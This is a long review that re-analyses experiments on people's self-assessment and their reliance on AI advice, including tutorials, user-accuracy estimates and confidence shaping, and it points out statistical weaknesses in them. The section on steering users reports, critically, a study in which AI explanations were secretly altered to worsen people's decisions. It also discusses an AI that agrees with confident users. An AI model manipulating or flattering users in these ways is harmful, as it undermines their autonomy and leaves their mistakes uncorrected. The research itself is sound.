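When they disagreed with the AI, overestimators switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who estimated their score correctly. The overestimators' RAIR was also less than half as high. Chance is very unlikely to explain either difference. But people who underestimated themselves got the best results, which is odd if accurate self-assessment is what helps people use an AI.

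The RSR figures rest on very little data. The AI gave wrong advice on only two questions in each batch, and a question counts only if the participant's first answer was right. As Kuiper notes, most participants therefore scored either 0 or 1. RSR is undefined for someone who answered both questions wrong at first, but the test statistics in the thesis imply that the analysis included such people, probably as zeros. If so, a low RSR may mean only that a person began with the wrong answers.

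### How ignoring the AI can turn someone into an overestimator

In their definition of overestimation, He and colleagues subtract a person's score after advice from the person's estimate. Whether someone counts as an overestimator therefore depends partly on how much advice they took, a problem the researchers don't discuss.

Suppose two people expect to get four of the six questions right. One follows the AI on every question, gets four right, and counts as accurate. The other keeps all their own answers, gets two right, and counts as overestimating by two. They may be equally good at logic and have the same opinion of their ability, but the second person counts as an overestimator because they relied less on the AI.

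This effect could be large. If everyone expected to get four answers right and had a 41.4% chance of getting each question right alone, about 80% of those who never took the AI's advice would count as overestimators, while none of those who always took it would. An experimenter would then find a strong link between overestimation and low reliance, even though everyone had the same ability and expected the same score.

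In the real data, people's opinions of themselves varied little with their scores. Kuiper reports that participants also ranked themselves against the others on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rank was between 53 and 60 for the lowest scorers, the highest scorers and the whole sample. If people's estimates of their own scores varied as little, whether someone counted as an overestimator depended mostly on their actual score.

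A second analysis has the same problem. In it, He and colleagues compared the quarter of participants with the lowest scores to the quarter with the highest. In the lowest quarter, 73% of people had overestimated themselves, compared with 11% in the highest. The lowest quarter also had a lower RAIR (0.21 compared with 0.64), which the researchers take as evidence that the Dunning-Kruger effect reduces reliance. But taking good advice raises a person's score, so people who took little of it were more likely to be in the lowest quarter.

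A better test would ask people how many of their first answers were right, then compare that estimate with the number they actually got right before seeing the advice. The experimenters had already recorded the first answers, so they would only have needed to ask one more question.

### An earlier experiment that measured familiarity first

In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by asking people about themselves before showing them any advice. They had 529 Mechanical Turk workers play the Diner's Dilemma, a game in which three diners repeatedly eat out and split the bill equally. Each diner orders either a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. In any one round, lobster earns a diner more points, but all three earn more if they all order hotdogs than if they all order lobster.

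The other two diners were computer programs that tended to copy the participant's previous order but sometimes betrayed or forgave. Participants had to work out how the programs behaved and which dish would earn them more in the long run. They could move the mouse over an adviser called the Dining Guru to see its recommendation.

Before playing, participants rated how familiar they were with games of this kind. Those who claimed more familiarity followed the adviser less, by 0.29 standard deviations for each standard deviation of familiarity. They also did worse on a test of the rules and made the best move slightly less often. Ignoring the adviser was usually a mistake, because it recommended the best move 78% of the time when it worked properly, while participants made the best move 59% of the time. Even the version with the most deliberate errors recommended the best move 60% of the time.

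People who claimed more familiarity also said they trusted the adviser more, although they followed it less. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that some may have claimed to trust it to please the experimenters, while others may have thought the advice was good but expected to do better themselves. This shows why researchers separate trust from reliance.

This is better evidence than the logic experiment gives that people with an inflated view of themselves tend to rely less on the adviser, because they rated themselves before following the adviser could affect the rating. It doesn't show that one causes the other. Inattentive participants may have agreed with whatever the questionnaires said, learned the rules badly, and rarely looked at the adviser, which would produce the same pattern without overconfidence.

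Familiarity is also only a rough stand-in for overestimation. Schaffer and colleagues did not ask participants to estimate how well they would do or had done, so the experiment can't show how many were overconfident.

### What changed after the tutorial

He and colleagues gave the tutorial to 87 people who had misjudged their score on the first batch of questions. On average, their estimates were off by 1.67 questions in the first batch and 1.14 in the second. The drop was statistically significant for the whole group, and for overestimators and underestimators separately.

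The results for accuracy and reliance went in opposite directions for the two groups.

| | Overestimators (50 people) | p | Underestimators (37 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46% → 51% | 0.075 | 73% → 55% | below 0.001 |
| Switch fraction | 0.31 → 0.36 | 0.147 | 0.47 → 0.48 | 0.592 |
| RAIR | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.038 | 0.68 → 0.45 | 0.006 |
| RSR | 0.29 → 0.52 | 0.020 | 0.72 → 0.30 | below 0.001 |

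The researchers had four hypotheses to test, so they lowered the usual significance threshold of 0.05 to 0.0125. None of the overestimators' gains in the table is significant at that level. The closest was the rise in their accuracy from 27% to 41% on questions where they had first disagreed with the AI (p = 0.013).

The abstract nevertheless calls the tutorial "highly effective" at improving both self-assessment and appropriate reliance in people who overestimate themselves. Other parts of the paper describe the improvement in reliance more cautiously, as limited and not significant.

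The tests were also one-sided, meaning they checked for a change in only one direction. This roughly halves the p-value when the change goes that way. For underestimators, the researchers tested for a decline, although they had hypothesized that the tutorial would improve reliance. The decline in underestimators' accuracy would still be significant in a two-sided test, but the results for overestimators would be even weaker.

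He and colleagues also argue that better self-assessment explains much of the overestimators' improvement, and report that it accounted for 59.3% of the change in accuracy. But they measure self-assessment as a person's estimate minus their actual score, so a change in the score automatically changes this measure too. If someone expects four right answers each time and their score rises from two to three, their overestimation falls from two to one even though their opinion of themselves hasn't changed. If nobody's estimates had changed, the same calculation would have given 100%.

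### Explanations for the harm to underestimators

He and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in underestimators' accuracy from 73% to 55%. The first is that the tutorial made underestimators think too highly of themselves. Some may have made few mistakes in it, noticed mainly the AI's mistakes, and concluded that they were better than the AI. The second is that seeing the AI make mistakes made them less willing to rely on it, as happened to the forecasters who watched a statistical model err.

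Underestimators followed the AI about as much after the tutorial as before, although both explanations imply that they should have followed it less. Their switch fraction was 0.47 before and 0.48 after, and their final answers matched the AI's advice about as often as before (68% and 70%). However, they got worse results from the advice after the tutorial.

A simpler explanation is that the tutorial had no effect on underestimators. The other two could still hold if underestimators became more stubborn on some questions and less stubborn on others, but neither predicts that.

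### Scores that would have moved without a tutorial

He and colleagues formed the two groups from participants' first-batch results, so the underestimators tended to have high scores and the overestimators low ones. With only six questions in each batch, regression to the mean will usually lower the underestimators' scores and raise the overestimators' scores in the next batch, whatever happens between the batches.

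The published figures allow a rough estimate of how far the scores would have drifted. Across all participants, scores on the first batch had a standard deviation of about 0.205, and averages over both batches had one of 0.16. If a person's two scores were perfectly related, these figures would be the same. If the scores were unrelated, the second figure would be about 0.145. Assuming equal spread in both batches, the correlation between the two scores is

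r = 2 × (0.16 ÷ 0.205)² − 1 ≈ 0.2

A person's score on the first batch is therefore a weak predictor of their score on the second. The best guess for a group's second score is a fifth of the way from the overall average of 57% to the group's first score.

| | First batch | Second batch, expected from drift alone | Second batch, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimators | 73% | about 60% | 55% |
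| Overestimators | 46% | about 55% | 51% |

Drift alone would explain about 13 points of the underestimators' 18-point fall. It would also have raised the overestimators' accuracy by about nine points, but they gained only five. Both groups did a little worse than drift alone would predict, but they were so small that either shortfall could easily be due to chance.

The improvement in self-assessment has a similar problem. The researchers left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so each remaining person had been wrong by at least one question. Some of them would estimate correctly the second time by luck, which would lower the group's average error.

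### People who had no tutorial improved just as much

Kuiper compared the 87 people who had the tutorial with 86 of those who instead answered the middle four questions without feedback. All 86 had misjudged their first-batch score.

| | With tutorial | Without tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Error in self-assessment, first batch | 1.67 questions | 1.69 questions |
| Error in self-assessment, second batch | 1.14 questions | 1.22 questions |
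| Accuracy, second batch | 52.7% | 56.8% |
| Switch fraction, second batch | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| RAIR, second batch | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| RSR, second batch | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Self-assessment improved almost as much without the tutorial as with it, and the small difference could easily be chance (p = 0.76). Kuiper concludes that the data do not support crediting the tutorial with the improvement. The later paper reports only the improvement among people who had the tutorial, so its readers can't see that the others improved too.

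None of the differences in accuracy or reliance is statistically significant at the 0.0125 threshold either, though most favour the people without the tutorial. The accuracy figures imply that the tutorial's average effect was between a loss of about ten points and a gain of about two, so a large average benefit is unlikely.

He and colleagues made a similar comparison with all 249 participants, including those whose first estimates had been right. The tutorial had no significant effect on any measure of accuracy or reliance in the second batch. They suggest that it helped overestimators and harmed underestimators, so the effects cancelled out. That is possible, but drift would also make one group's scores rise and the other's fall.

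To tell these explanations apart, one would have to split the people who had no tutorial into overestimators and underestimators as well. If their underestimators also fell from about 73% to 60% or lower, the tutorial probably did little harm, but if they stayed close to 73%, the harm would be real. Neither the paper nor Kuiper's thesis reports this comparison, but it needs no new experiment, because the researchers have since released their data and analysis code as *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2023 paper "Knowing About Knowing"* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2025).

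Later work also makes it unclear whether such a tutorial would reach the right people. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes two experiments in which people used AI on logic problems from the US law school admission test. The usual Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, disappeared. So when everyone has an AI's help, the weakest performers may not be the ones who most need correcting. These experiments did not test a tutorial, so they are not a replication.

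### A tutorial that made the AI look worse than it was

He et al. conclude that the tutorial did not change people's trust in the AI, which averaged 3.00 out of 5 before it and 3.02 after. But people without the tutorial ended up trusting the AI more, at 3.32 on average (p = 0.0085). This is the only reported difference between the two groups that meets the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

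The more likely reason is that the tutorial showed people the AI's mistakes, though Kuiper suggests that they found it tedious. The AI was right on only two of the four tutorial questions, compared with four of six in the main batches. (The paper's discussion mentions one mistake in the tutorial, but its methods section and the thesis both give two.) People without the tutorial saw the same wrong advice without being told it was wrong.

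The tutorial therefore gave people a false impression of the AI. In the main batches, its advice was right 67% of the time, while participants working alone were right about 41%. The tutorial questions were about as hard as the others for people in a pilot study. A participant who learned from all four answers could have concluded that the AI was right half the time, only slightly more often than they were. Even someone who learned to judge their own ability perfectly would then have had too little reason to follow the AI.

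This flaw is specific to this tutorial, so other tutorials could still work. If the AI had been right on three questions out of four, the tutorial would have slightly overstated its accuracy instead. It would be better to use more questions, or to tell people how accurate the AI is over many cases. He and colleagues recommend that future tutorials show the strengths and weaknesses of both the person and the AI. They tested only one tutorial, so their results give no direct evidence on whether such a tutorial would work.

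Kruger and Dunning had found that training people in logic made their self-assessments more accurate, and He and colleagues hoped their explanations would have a similar effect. But with only four questions, people had at most four mistakes corrected, which teaches them little about reasoning, especially if each mistake is of a different kind.

### Highlights did not help either

The highlights marked the five passages that a language model trained on these questions weighted most heavily. He and colleagues hoped the highlights would help people see why the AI recommended an answer, and so recognise when their own was wrong. In the first batch, people with highlights got 55.2% right and people without them 59.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The highlights didn't measurably strengthen the tutorial's effect, and only 35 of the 124 people who saw them rated them helpful or very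 helpful.

The highlights gave people little help in judging the advice. A passage can matter to an argument without supporting the AI's answer, and participants had to work out how the highlights related to the answer. The model could also produce highlights for any of the four options, so wrong recommendations came with highlights too.

Schaffer and colleagues also tested explanations by showing some participants a bar chart of the points the adviser predicted for each dish. In the quarter who claimed the least familiarity with the game, the chart raised the share of advice followed from about 30% to 40%. It had no measurable effect on how often the other participants followed advice. But it made the quarter who claimed the most familiarity worse at keeping track of how the other diners were behaving, perhaps because it gave them too much to take in.

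## Income prediction: showing an estimate of the user's accuracy beside the AI's

A tutorial or a total score leaves people to work out for themselves which of their answers to doubt. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) describe a system that estimates how likely a particular user is to be right on a particular case, and compares that with the AI's chance of being right. They call each probability a correctness likelihood.

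Participants saw five details about a US adult (age, years of education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours) and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The profiles came from Adult Income, a public dataset of 48,842 records. The AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up the weighted effects of the details and turns the total into a probability. Such models tend to be well calibrated, so the AI's confidence could serve as its correctness likelihood.

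To estimate how likely a user is to be right, Ma and colleagues assumed that people tend to solve similar problems in similar ways, so someone who does well on cases like the present one will probably do well on it too. They decided against asking users how confident they were because participants' stated confidence had no significant relation to their accuracy in a small study they ran.

### How the system estimates a user's chance of being right

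A user who has judged 20 profiles may not have seen any that closely resemble the next one. The system therefore builds a rough model of how the user decides and tests it on profiles with known incomes.

The user first judges 20 profiles without the AI. The system fits a decision tree (a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction) to these answers and turns it into if-then rules. One rule might predict a high income for married people with more than 13 years of education. The user can then change, add or delete rules. For each new profile, the system finds the ten most similar ones in the AI's training data, applies the user's rules to them, and checks the results against the real incomes.

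More similar profiles count for more:

user's likelihood = average over the ten profiles of [w × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − w) × 0.5], where w = 2 ÷ (2 + distance)

The distance measures how much a profile differs from the new one. An identical profile has a w of 1 and counts in full. A very different profile has a w near 0 and adds about 0.5, the average for a coin toss.

Suppose five of the ten profiles are at distance 0.5, so their w is 0.8, and five are at distance 2, so their w is 0.5. The user's rules are right on four of the near profiles and three of the far ones. A near profile adds 0.9 if the rules are right and 0.1 if they are wrong, while a far one adds 0.75 or 0.25. The total is 4 × 0.9 + 0.1 + 3 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25 = 6.45, and dividing by ten gives a 64.5% likelihood that the user is right. The system therefore rates the user as more likely to be right than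 the AI if the AI's confidence is 60%, but less likely if it is 80%.

The user's rules were right on 70% of the ten profiles, but the formula lowered the estimate towards 50%. The AI's confidence isn't lowered in this way, so the comparison slightly favours the AI. This bias is probably small, because with about 34,000 profiles in the training data, the ten nearest will usually be very close.

Noise is a bigger problem. If a user's rules are right on 70% of profiles of some kind, their score on ten such profiles will often be off by 14 points by luck. The AI's confidence averaged 60% on half the cases and 80% on the other half, so an error of that size could easily change whether the user or the AI appears more accurate.

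### How good the estimates were

Ma and colleagues tested the method on 30 online participants, who judged another 20 profiles alone. The original rules predicted 77.5% of their answers and the edited rules 80.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The system's average estimate of each participant's likelihood of being correct correlated at 0.48 with their actual accuracy. The estimates therefore distinguished stronger participants from weaker ones to some extent, but this doesn't show that they could distinguish one person's easy cases from their hard ones.

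A second test comes closer to that question. On cases where only the user or only the AI was right, the system picked the right one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the usual rule of trusting the AI when its confidence is above 70%. Using that rule amounts to assuming that every user has a 70% chance of being right on every case. This was about the true average, so estimating the user's accuracy case by case does seem to help. But Ma and colleagues did not compare their system with a single model of the average participant, so much of the improvement may come from identifying the cases most people find hard rather than from modelling the individual user.

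### Three ways to use the comparison

The main experiment had 289 participants from Prolific, all US residents with at least a bachelor's degree. They judged 20 profiles alone, edited their rules, and then judged 20 more, of which the AI got 14 right. One group had no AI for the second 20. The baseline group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, which is the usual design. The other three groups each used an interface based on comparing the user's estimated accuracy with the AI's.

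In the "direct display" group, two gauges beside the recommendation showed how likely the user and the AI were each estimated to be right, with a sentence on which was probably more likely to be right. The "adaptive workflow" made users answer before seeing the recommendation if their estimate was higher than the AI's, and otherwise showed it immediately. The "adaptive recommendation" interface always showed how each detail had influenced the AI's prediction, but hid the prediction itself when the user's estimate was higher.

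| Group | Accuracy | p, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% | not reported |
| Recommendation and AI's confidence (baseline) | 72.0% | |
| Direct display | 75.8% | 0.078 |
| Adaptive workflow | 76.7% | 0.027 |
| Adaptive recommendation | 75.4% | 0.078 |

All three interfaces led to higher accuracy than the AI (70%) or people achieved alone. Only the adaptive workflow was significantly better than the baseline, by 4.7 percentage points, or about one more right answer in 20. Given the spread of scores, the true gain could be from about one to eight points.

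The interfaces mainly reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, participants using the adaptive workflow (p = 0.017) or the adaptive recommendation (p < 0.001) agreed with it less often than the baseline group did. Participants using the direct display also agreed with it less often, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). When the AI was right, none of the interfaces made a significant difference, so there is no good evidence that they reduced under-reliance. Ma and colleagues suggest that there was little room for improvement in these cases because people working without AI already got 80% of them right.

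However, the adaptive recommendation group did worse than the baseline group on cases where the AI was right but had low confidence (p = 0.032). Ma and colleagues think that because these people often couldn't see the AI's advice, they got used to doing without it and became sceptical of it.

All participants judged the same 20 profiles, so the evidence on over-reliance comes from only six AI mistakes. The statistical tests account for differences between participants, but not for the chance that a different six mistakes would have been harder to spot.

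### What the estimate itself contributed

Making people answer first can reduce over-reliance without any estimate of their ability. The baseline group never had to answer first, while the adaptive workflow group did whenever the system rated them more accurate than the AI. To find out whether the estimate helped, the experimenters would have needed another group that answered first on every case, or on cases picked at random. The direct display avoided this problem because it didn't change the order of steps, but the evidence that it worked is weaker.

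We can also work out roughly how much the estimate could have helped. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 cases. People without the AI got 80% of those 14 right and 72.1% of all 20, so they must have got about 54% of the other six right. Either the person or the AI, but not both, was therefore right on about six of the 20 cases. The table assumes that in those cases the system and the simple 70% rule would have picked the right one as often as they did in the earlier test.

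| Strategy | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 70% |
| Always keep one's own answer | 72% |
| Follow the AI when its confidence is above 70% | 76% |
| Follow whichever the system rates as likelier to be right | 79% |
| Follow whichever is right, if either is | 86% |

The best group scored 76.7%, about what the baseline group could have reached by following the 70% rule. So a one-line instruction to follow that rule might have helped nearly as much as estimating each user's accuracy, though the experiment did not test this.

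Ma and colleagues think the gains were modest mainly because people and the AI were right on largely the same cases, and they suggest training an AI to be strong where people are weak. That would help, but judging by the table, people and the AI already differed enough for larger gains. Some of the gap between 79% and 86% must be impossible to close, since even perfect likelihoods give only the odds that someone is right.

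### Users who did not believe the estimate

In the direct display group, 14 of the 59 participants said they doubted the figures, and 15 said they ignored them. One objected that the AI "did not actually know about me". Another 19 said they followed whichever figure was higher.

Six participants said they looked at the figures only when they felt unsure, so the display couldn't correct mistakes they felt confident about. People who overrate themselves may also be the most likely to dismiss a low estimate of their accuracy, in which case the display would fail to help the people who most need it. Ma and colleagues do not report whether the participants who doubted their estimates were overconfident.

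Ma and colleagues suggest explaining more clearly to users how the system estimates their accuracy. But users who understood that the estimate depends on ten similar profiles and an imperfect copy of their own reasoning might reasonably doubt it more. The researchers also recommend telling users how uncertain the estimate is, and checking its reliability before anyone relies on it for serious decisions. If the system underrates a doctor's ability, for example, the doctor might give up a correct diagnosis.

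Their other solution is an adaptive workflow, which hides the two accuracy estimates and uses the comparison between them to set the order of steps. Participants who used it found the system's estimate of their ability more acceptable than participants who saw the estimate on gauges did (p < 0.01), although 26 of the 56 said the changing order had little influence on them.

### Steering people without telling them

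Replacing the figures with a change in the interface may reduce disbelief, but it makes the designers' influence on people's decisions harder to notice and question. In their later paper *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such nudges may compromise users' autonomy, and turn to methods that have people calibrate themselves.

In the 2023 experiment, users made every final decision, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much autonomy they felt they had. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an AI that narrowed the choice of actions improved people's performance but could make them feel less autonomous and find the work less meaningful. People may have minded reordering the steps less because it leaves every option open.

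But people's feeling of autonomy is a poor test if they don't notice they are being steered. The experiments in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used models of how people respond to an AI to alter its explanations. Explanations altered to help people led to better decisions in most tasks, while those altered to do harm led to less fair decisions. Participants generally noticed nothing odd. A model of the user's reasoning could presumably be misused in the same way.

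*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) suggests a gentler version that lets confident users ask for advice instead of hiding it from them. This would have let the adaptive recommendation group see the good advice they missed, but overconfident users might never ask.

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, change the advice itself. Their system switches between two AI models, one trained to agree with people on cases where they tend to be confident, and one trained to be accurate where they tend to be unsure. They argue that people who often see the AI agree with them will be more willing to listen when they need help. In tests on users simulated from data on real people's accuracy and confidence, this raised the accuracy of final decisions by up to 9% compared with a standard model. The system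 doesn't need to measure the user's confidence while it runs. But an AI that agrees with people when they are confident can't correct their confident mistakes, and users who learned why it agreed with them might stop trusting it.

### Shaping self-confidence, and the claimed gain of nearly 50%

In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) propose shaping users' self-confidence. Unlike calibration, shaping raises or lowers self-confidence to whatever level will lead the user to rely on the AI appropriately. They state in the abstract that shaping can improve team performance by nearly 50%, but they did not test an intervention that achieves this.

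The experimenters asked 121 UK residents to read 20 texts of about 50 words, each summarising a company's call with financial analysts. Participants predicted whether the company's shares would rise or fall over three days, using a slider from −100 to 100 that recorded their answer and their self-confidence, as in the age-guessing experiment. They then saw an AI's prediction, which the experimenters labelled at random as 51% or 80% accurate, and moved the slider again.

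Takayanagi and colleagues split the decisions into those with above-median and below-median confidence. For each half, they calculated the switch fraction.

| | High self-confidence | Low self-confidence | Change if shaping succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right | 27.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% more switching |
| Switched when the AI was wrong | 20.9% | 43.2% | 51.6% less switching |

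The headline figure comes from the first row, where the switch fraction rises from 27.9% to 41.2%. That is 13.3 percentage points, or nearly half of 27.9%. The headline figure is this relative change in the switch fraction, not a change in the share of correct decisions. Suppose a user disagrees with the AI on 100 cases, the AI is right on 50 of them, and the user is confident on half of the cases where the AI is right and half of those where it is wrong. At the rates in the table, the user would be right on about 51 cases. Perfect shaping would raise that to about 60, a gain of nine percentage points on disagreements. The gain across all cases would be smaller, because shaping doesn't change the cases where the user and the AI already agree.

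Even this assumes that the system lowers people's confidence whenever the AI is right and raises it whenever the AI is wrong. A system that knew when the AI was right could just show people the correct answer. The benefit is much less certain without that knowledge. At the same rates, lowering confidence in every case works better than raising it in every case only if the AI is right in more than about 63% of disagreements.

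The calculation also assumes that people whose confidence has changed will behave like people who already had that level of confidence. But unsure people may have switched more often because their cases were harder, which may also have happened with the noisy photographs. People's beliefs about the AI matter too, and in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) they influenced delegation more than self-confidence did. Takayanagi and colleagues acknowledge that perfect control over confidence is unrealistic, and present their figures as an upper bound.

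### What 67% accuracy would mean for the rest

Takayanagi and colleagues propose shaping people's confidence by rewording the text they read before making a prediction. The system would therefore have to predict people's confidence before they answer. The researchers trained simple models to do this from people's background and the text. The best models correctly predicted whether confidence would be above or below the median about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

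Suppose people are confident on half of 200 decisions, and such a model is used to identify that half. If its errors are equally common in both directions, it will pick 67 decisions on which people are confident and 33 on which they are already unsure, and miss the other 33 confident ones. A system that lowers confidence on the decisions picked will make the unsure people doubt themselves even more. That does little harm if the AI is right. But if the AI is wrong, people who were already switching to wrong answers 43% of the time will probably do so more often. When the system tries to raise confidence instead, the same kind of error makes confident people even more confident and more likely to reject good advice.

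The other 67 people are not necessarily overconfident either, because the models predict whether someone will feel confident, not whether they will be right. To avoid undermining the people whose confidence is justified, the system would also need an estimate of each user's accuracy on the case, like the one Ma and colleagues built.

The models may do worse with new users. Takayanagi and colleagues split their data at random, apparently by decision rather than by person, so the models could have learned the habits of people they were later tested on. Judging people by their general traits may also not work well. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's tendency to over-rely on AI was stable during the study, but personality measures could not conclusively predict it. It recommends adapting the help to how a person uses the AI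 instead.

Rewording is also a crude way to adjust confidence. Participants were more confident after reading positive or negative versions of a text than neutral ones, probably because of the wording, since the versions were assigned at random. But the strength of the wording explained only about 5% of the variation in confidence. More positive wording about a company may also persuade people that its shares will rise, which would change their answer as well as their confidence in it. Investors would have good reason to object to a tool that reworded their information to change how confident they felt.

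## Feedback, bets and counter-arguments: three ways to calibrate self-confidence

Many participants who saw a computer's estimate of their accuracy didn't believe it. In *Are You Really Sure?*, published in May 2024, Ma and colleagues instead tried to help people judge their own answers better, and left them to compare their confidence with the AI's. More than a year later, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* still called this approach "relatively underexplored".

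Ma and colleagues ran three experiments on the income task from their 2023 study, this time showing eight details of each person instead of five. Participants gave their confidence on a slider from 50% to 100%. The AI was again a logistic regression, and the researchers chose 20 profiles on which its confidence matched its accuracy. On ten of them, its confidence averaged 60% and it was right on six. On the other ten, its confidence averaged 90% and it was right on nine.

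### How misplaced confidence blocks good advice or lets in bad

ECE describes a whole set of answers, so Ma and colleagues also propose a measure for single answers, called confidence-correctness matching. They sort each answer by whether it is right and whether the person's confidence in it is high or low.

| First answer | Confidence | Label | What tends to happen if the AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
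| Right | High | Matched | The person keeps it and ends up right |
| Wrong | High | Overconfident | The person keeps it and misses good advice |
| Right | Low | Underconfident | The person gives it up for bad advice |
| Wrong | Low | Matched | The person takes good advice |

The income question has only two answers, so when the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The last column assumes that people keep their answer when they feel sure of it and switch to the AI's when they don't. The students who solved visual puzzles for Cohen and colleagues behaved roughly like this, since they adopted the AI's answer less often when they were more confident.

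Even a perfectly calibrated person will have many mismatches. If someone's 60% answers are right 60% of the time, the six in ten that are right still count as underconfident. Ma and colleagues chose the 20 profiles in these experiments to make the AI well calibrated, but it also had mismatches. They counted its confidence as high above 75%, and by that rule it matched on only 13 profiles.

### People with worse calibration made more mistakes of both kinds

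In the first experiment, 94 people from Prolific judged the 20 profiles, first alone and then with the AI's advice, with no intervention to change their self-confidence. When people's first answers differed from the AI's, their final answers were wrong more often if their confidence had been mismatched than if it had been matched.

Ma and colleagues take this as support for their account, but a gap like this can appear even if confidence has no effect on switching. Suppose someone disagrees with the AI on 100 cases and is confident on 80 of them. Whether confident or not, they are right half the time and keep 70% of their answers. Of their 50 mismatched answers, 40 start out wrong, and they end up wrong on 31 (62%). Of their 50 matched answers, 40 start out right, and they end up wrong on 19 (38%). The gap appears because people keep most of their first answers, and most of this person's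 mismatched answers were wrong to begin with.

People with a higher ECE tended to under-rely on the AI more often (a rank correlation of 0.404) and also to over-rely on it more often (0.343). With 94 people, the true correlations could be from about 0.2 to 0.55, so the links are probably real but moderate.

Differences in skill could explain both correlations. Two people might both state 85% confidence on every profile and never change an answer after seeing the AI's.

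| | More skilled person | Less skilled person |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI is right | 13 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Right when the AI is wrong | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Under-reliance | 13% | 33% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 60% |

The less skilled person has a higher ECE and more errors of both kinds, though both people are equally confident and neither uses the AI. Ma and colleagues' measures of under-reliance and over-reliance count every wrong final answer, so they partly measure how good people are at the task. Caplin and colleagues dealt with this problem in their age-guessing experiment by comparing people of equal ability, but these correlations don't adjust for ability.

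The correlation with over-reliance is especially hard to attribute to self-confidence. People who are too sure of themselves should reject bad advice as well as good. So if confidence drove reliance and most participants were overconfident, as most were in the age-guessing experiment, people with a higher ECE should have over-relied less. Differences in skill would produce the positive correlation that Ma and colleagues found. They acknowledge that correlation does not show causation.

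The experiment also varied whether participants saw the AI's confidence. Showing it did not significantly change their accuracy or ECE. It reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, which suggests that people simply followed the AI's advice less often.

### The three methods as participants met them

The second experiment involved no AI and compared three ways of calibrating people's confidence. Each of the 241 participants judged ten profiles with no help, and later judged 20 more for the main test. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of the three methods.

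**Arguing the opposite.** After choosing an answer but before stating their confidence, participants had to say which details of the profile might favour the other answer and give the most likely reason they might be wrong. Someone who had guessed a high income for a married manager might point out that he works only 20 hours a week. The method adapts the "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that their plan has failed and try to explain why.

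**Betting.** Participants started with 200 coins, worth $1 in total, and could bet up to ten on each answer before stating their confidence. They won the amount they bet if they were right and lost it if they were wrong. They didn't see their balance change during the task, because that would have revealed the correct answers.

These bets give people little reason to think about exactly how confident they are. If an answer has probability p of being right, each coin bet on it gains 2p − 1 coins on average, which is 0.1 coins at 55% and 0.9 coins at 95%. Since both are positive, someone who wants the largest average bonus should bet all ten coins in either case. A rule like the one in the age-guessing experiment, which made reporting honest probabilities the best strategy, would have suited calibration better.

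**Feedback.** This group judged 20 extra profiles before the main test. After each one, participants saw the correct answer and a label for their confidence (matched, overconfident or underconfident). A row of coloured blocks recorded the labels. At the end, a summary showed their accuracy, their average confidence, the share of answers with each label and their overall tendency, such as overconfidence. It also included a reliability diagram of their answers beside an ideal one. They then judged the 20 main profiles without feedback.

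Ma and colleagues combined the two kinds of feedback because people might remember only their most recent labels, and a summary alone wouldn't show which answers they had been too confident about.

If the labels followed the high-or-low rule in the table, they had a flaw too, because they rewarded overconfidence. Suppose a participant thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right. They can expect a "matched" label 60% of the time if they report high confidence, but only 40% of the time if they report low confidence. On a two-answer question, people should never think their chosen answer is less than 50% likely to be right, so anyone trying to collect "matched" labels should always claim high confidence.

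The reliability diagram doesn't have this flaw, but it divided only 20 answers among five bins. With four answers in a bin, the measured accuracy of someone whose true accuracy is 75% will typically be off by about 20 points by chance. Participants could easily have tried to correct apparent errors in their confidence that were only due to chance.

Better scoring may not be enough either. In an experiment by Martin and Mandel, described in *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025), neither feedback on outcomes nor feedback from a scoring rule designed to help people learn calibration reduced overconfidence.

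### What the methods changed, and what they cost

The four groups had similar accuracy and ECE on the first ten profiles. On the 20 main profiles, the methods had the following effects compared with the control group.

| Method | ECE | Accuracy | Cost to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing the opposite | Lower | Higher | More mental effort and a more complicated task |
| Betting | No significant difference | Higher | No worse experience |
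| Feedback | Lower | Higher | 20 extra profiles, but no worse experience |

Ma and colleagues suggest that all three methods raised accuracy by making people think more carefully. That seems likely for arguing the opposite, which made people look at the profile again. In the betting group, money may also have helped. Every right answer could win coins, while the usual $1 bonus went only to people who got more than 90% right, which few could expect to do. The feedback group had also seen the correct answers to 20 similar questions.

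According to Ma and colleagues, betting did not lower ECE because the possible loss of coins was not motivating enough. The largest bet was worth only five cents. But larger bets on the same terms would still have given people no reason to treat a 55% answer differently from a 95% one.

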